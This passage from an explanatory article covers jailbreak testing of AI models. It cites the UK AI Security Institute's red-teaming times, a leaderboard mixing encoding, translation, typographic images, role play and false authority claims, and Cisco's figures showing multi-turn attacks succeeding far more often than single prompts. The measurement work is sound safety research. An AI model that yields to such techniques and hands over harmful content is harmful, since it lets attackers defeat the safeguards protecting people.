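In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies also reported that finding a way past a model's safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months. Davies attributed such gains to investment in safeguards rather than greater intelligence, and reported only a weak relationship between a model's scores on capability tests and its resistance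 to jailbreaks.

A universal jailbreak shows transfer across topics, not across formats. Suppose a technique presents every question in Welsh and gets recipes for bread, cakes and biscuits. This shows that the technique works for three topics, but not whether the model would answer the same questions in English or in an image. The leaderboard keeps the technique the same and changes the question, which is the reverse of a matched pair.

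The leaderboard's techniques include some changes of format, such as encoding, translation and typographic images, along with role play and false claims of authority. The researchers mixed these techniques in most attacks, published the results by model and domain, and withheld details of the jailbreaks that worked to avoid helping attackers. The counts therefore don't show how much a change of format contributed. Each attack used at most one encoding, translation or image conversion, so combinations of formats were not tested.

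### Results by number of messages, and who reports them

Cisco's tests of commercial models come closer to a comparison of formats, because they report attack success rates separately for single messages and for several messages. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the tests used about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks over several messages, across 15 models. For more than half of the models, the two rates differed by at least 15 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from about 18% for single messages to 73% for several. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate for single messages but the lowest rate for several, at about 8%.

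Ranking these models by single messages would therefore produce a different order from ranking them by conversations, although the conversations also adapted to each model's replies.

Changing a setting within one model had an effect of similar size. Attacks over several messages succeeded 88% of the time against Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, and switching the mode on lowered the rate by more than 40 percentage points. According to Help Net Security, Cisco's researchers found no such variation between settings in any of the public benchmarks or model cards they reviewed. Model cards, also called system cards, are documents in which developers describe a model and the tests they ran on it.

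Most public data on model safety comes from the developers' own tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. FAR.AI says in its launch statement that developers have usually compared a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor. This can show progress, but it doesn't let customers compare companies. A single refusal rate also wouldn't show differences between formats, whoever did the testing.
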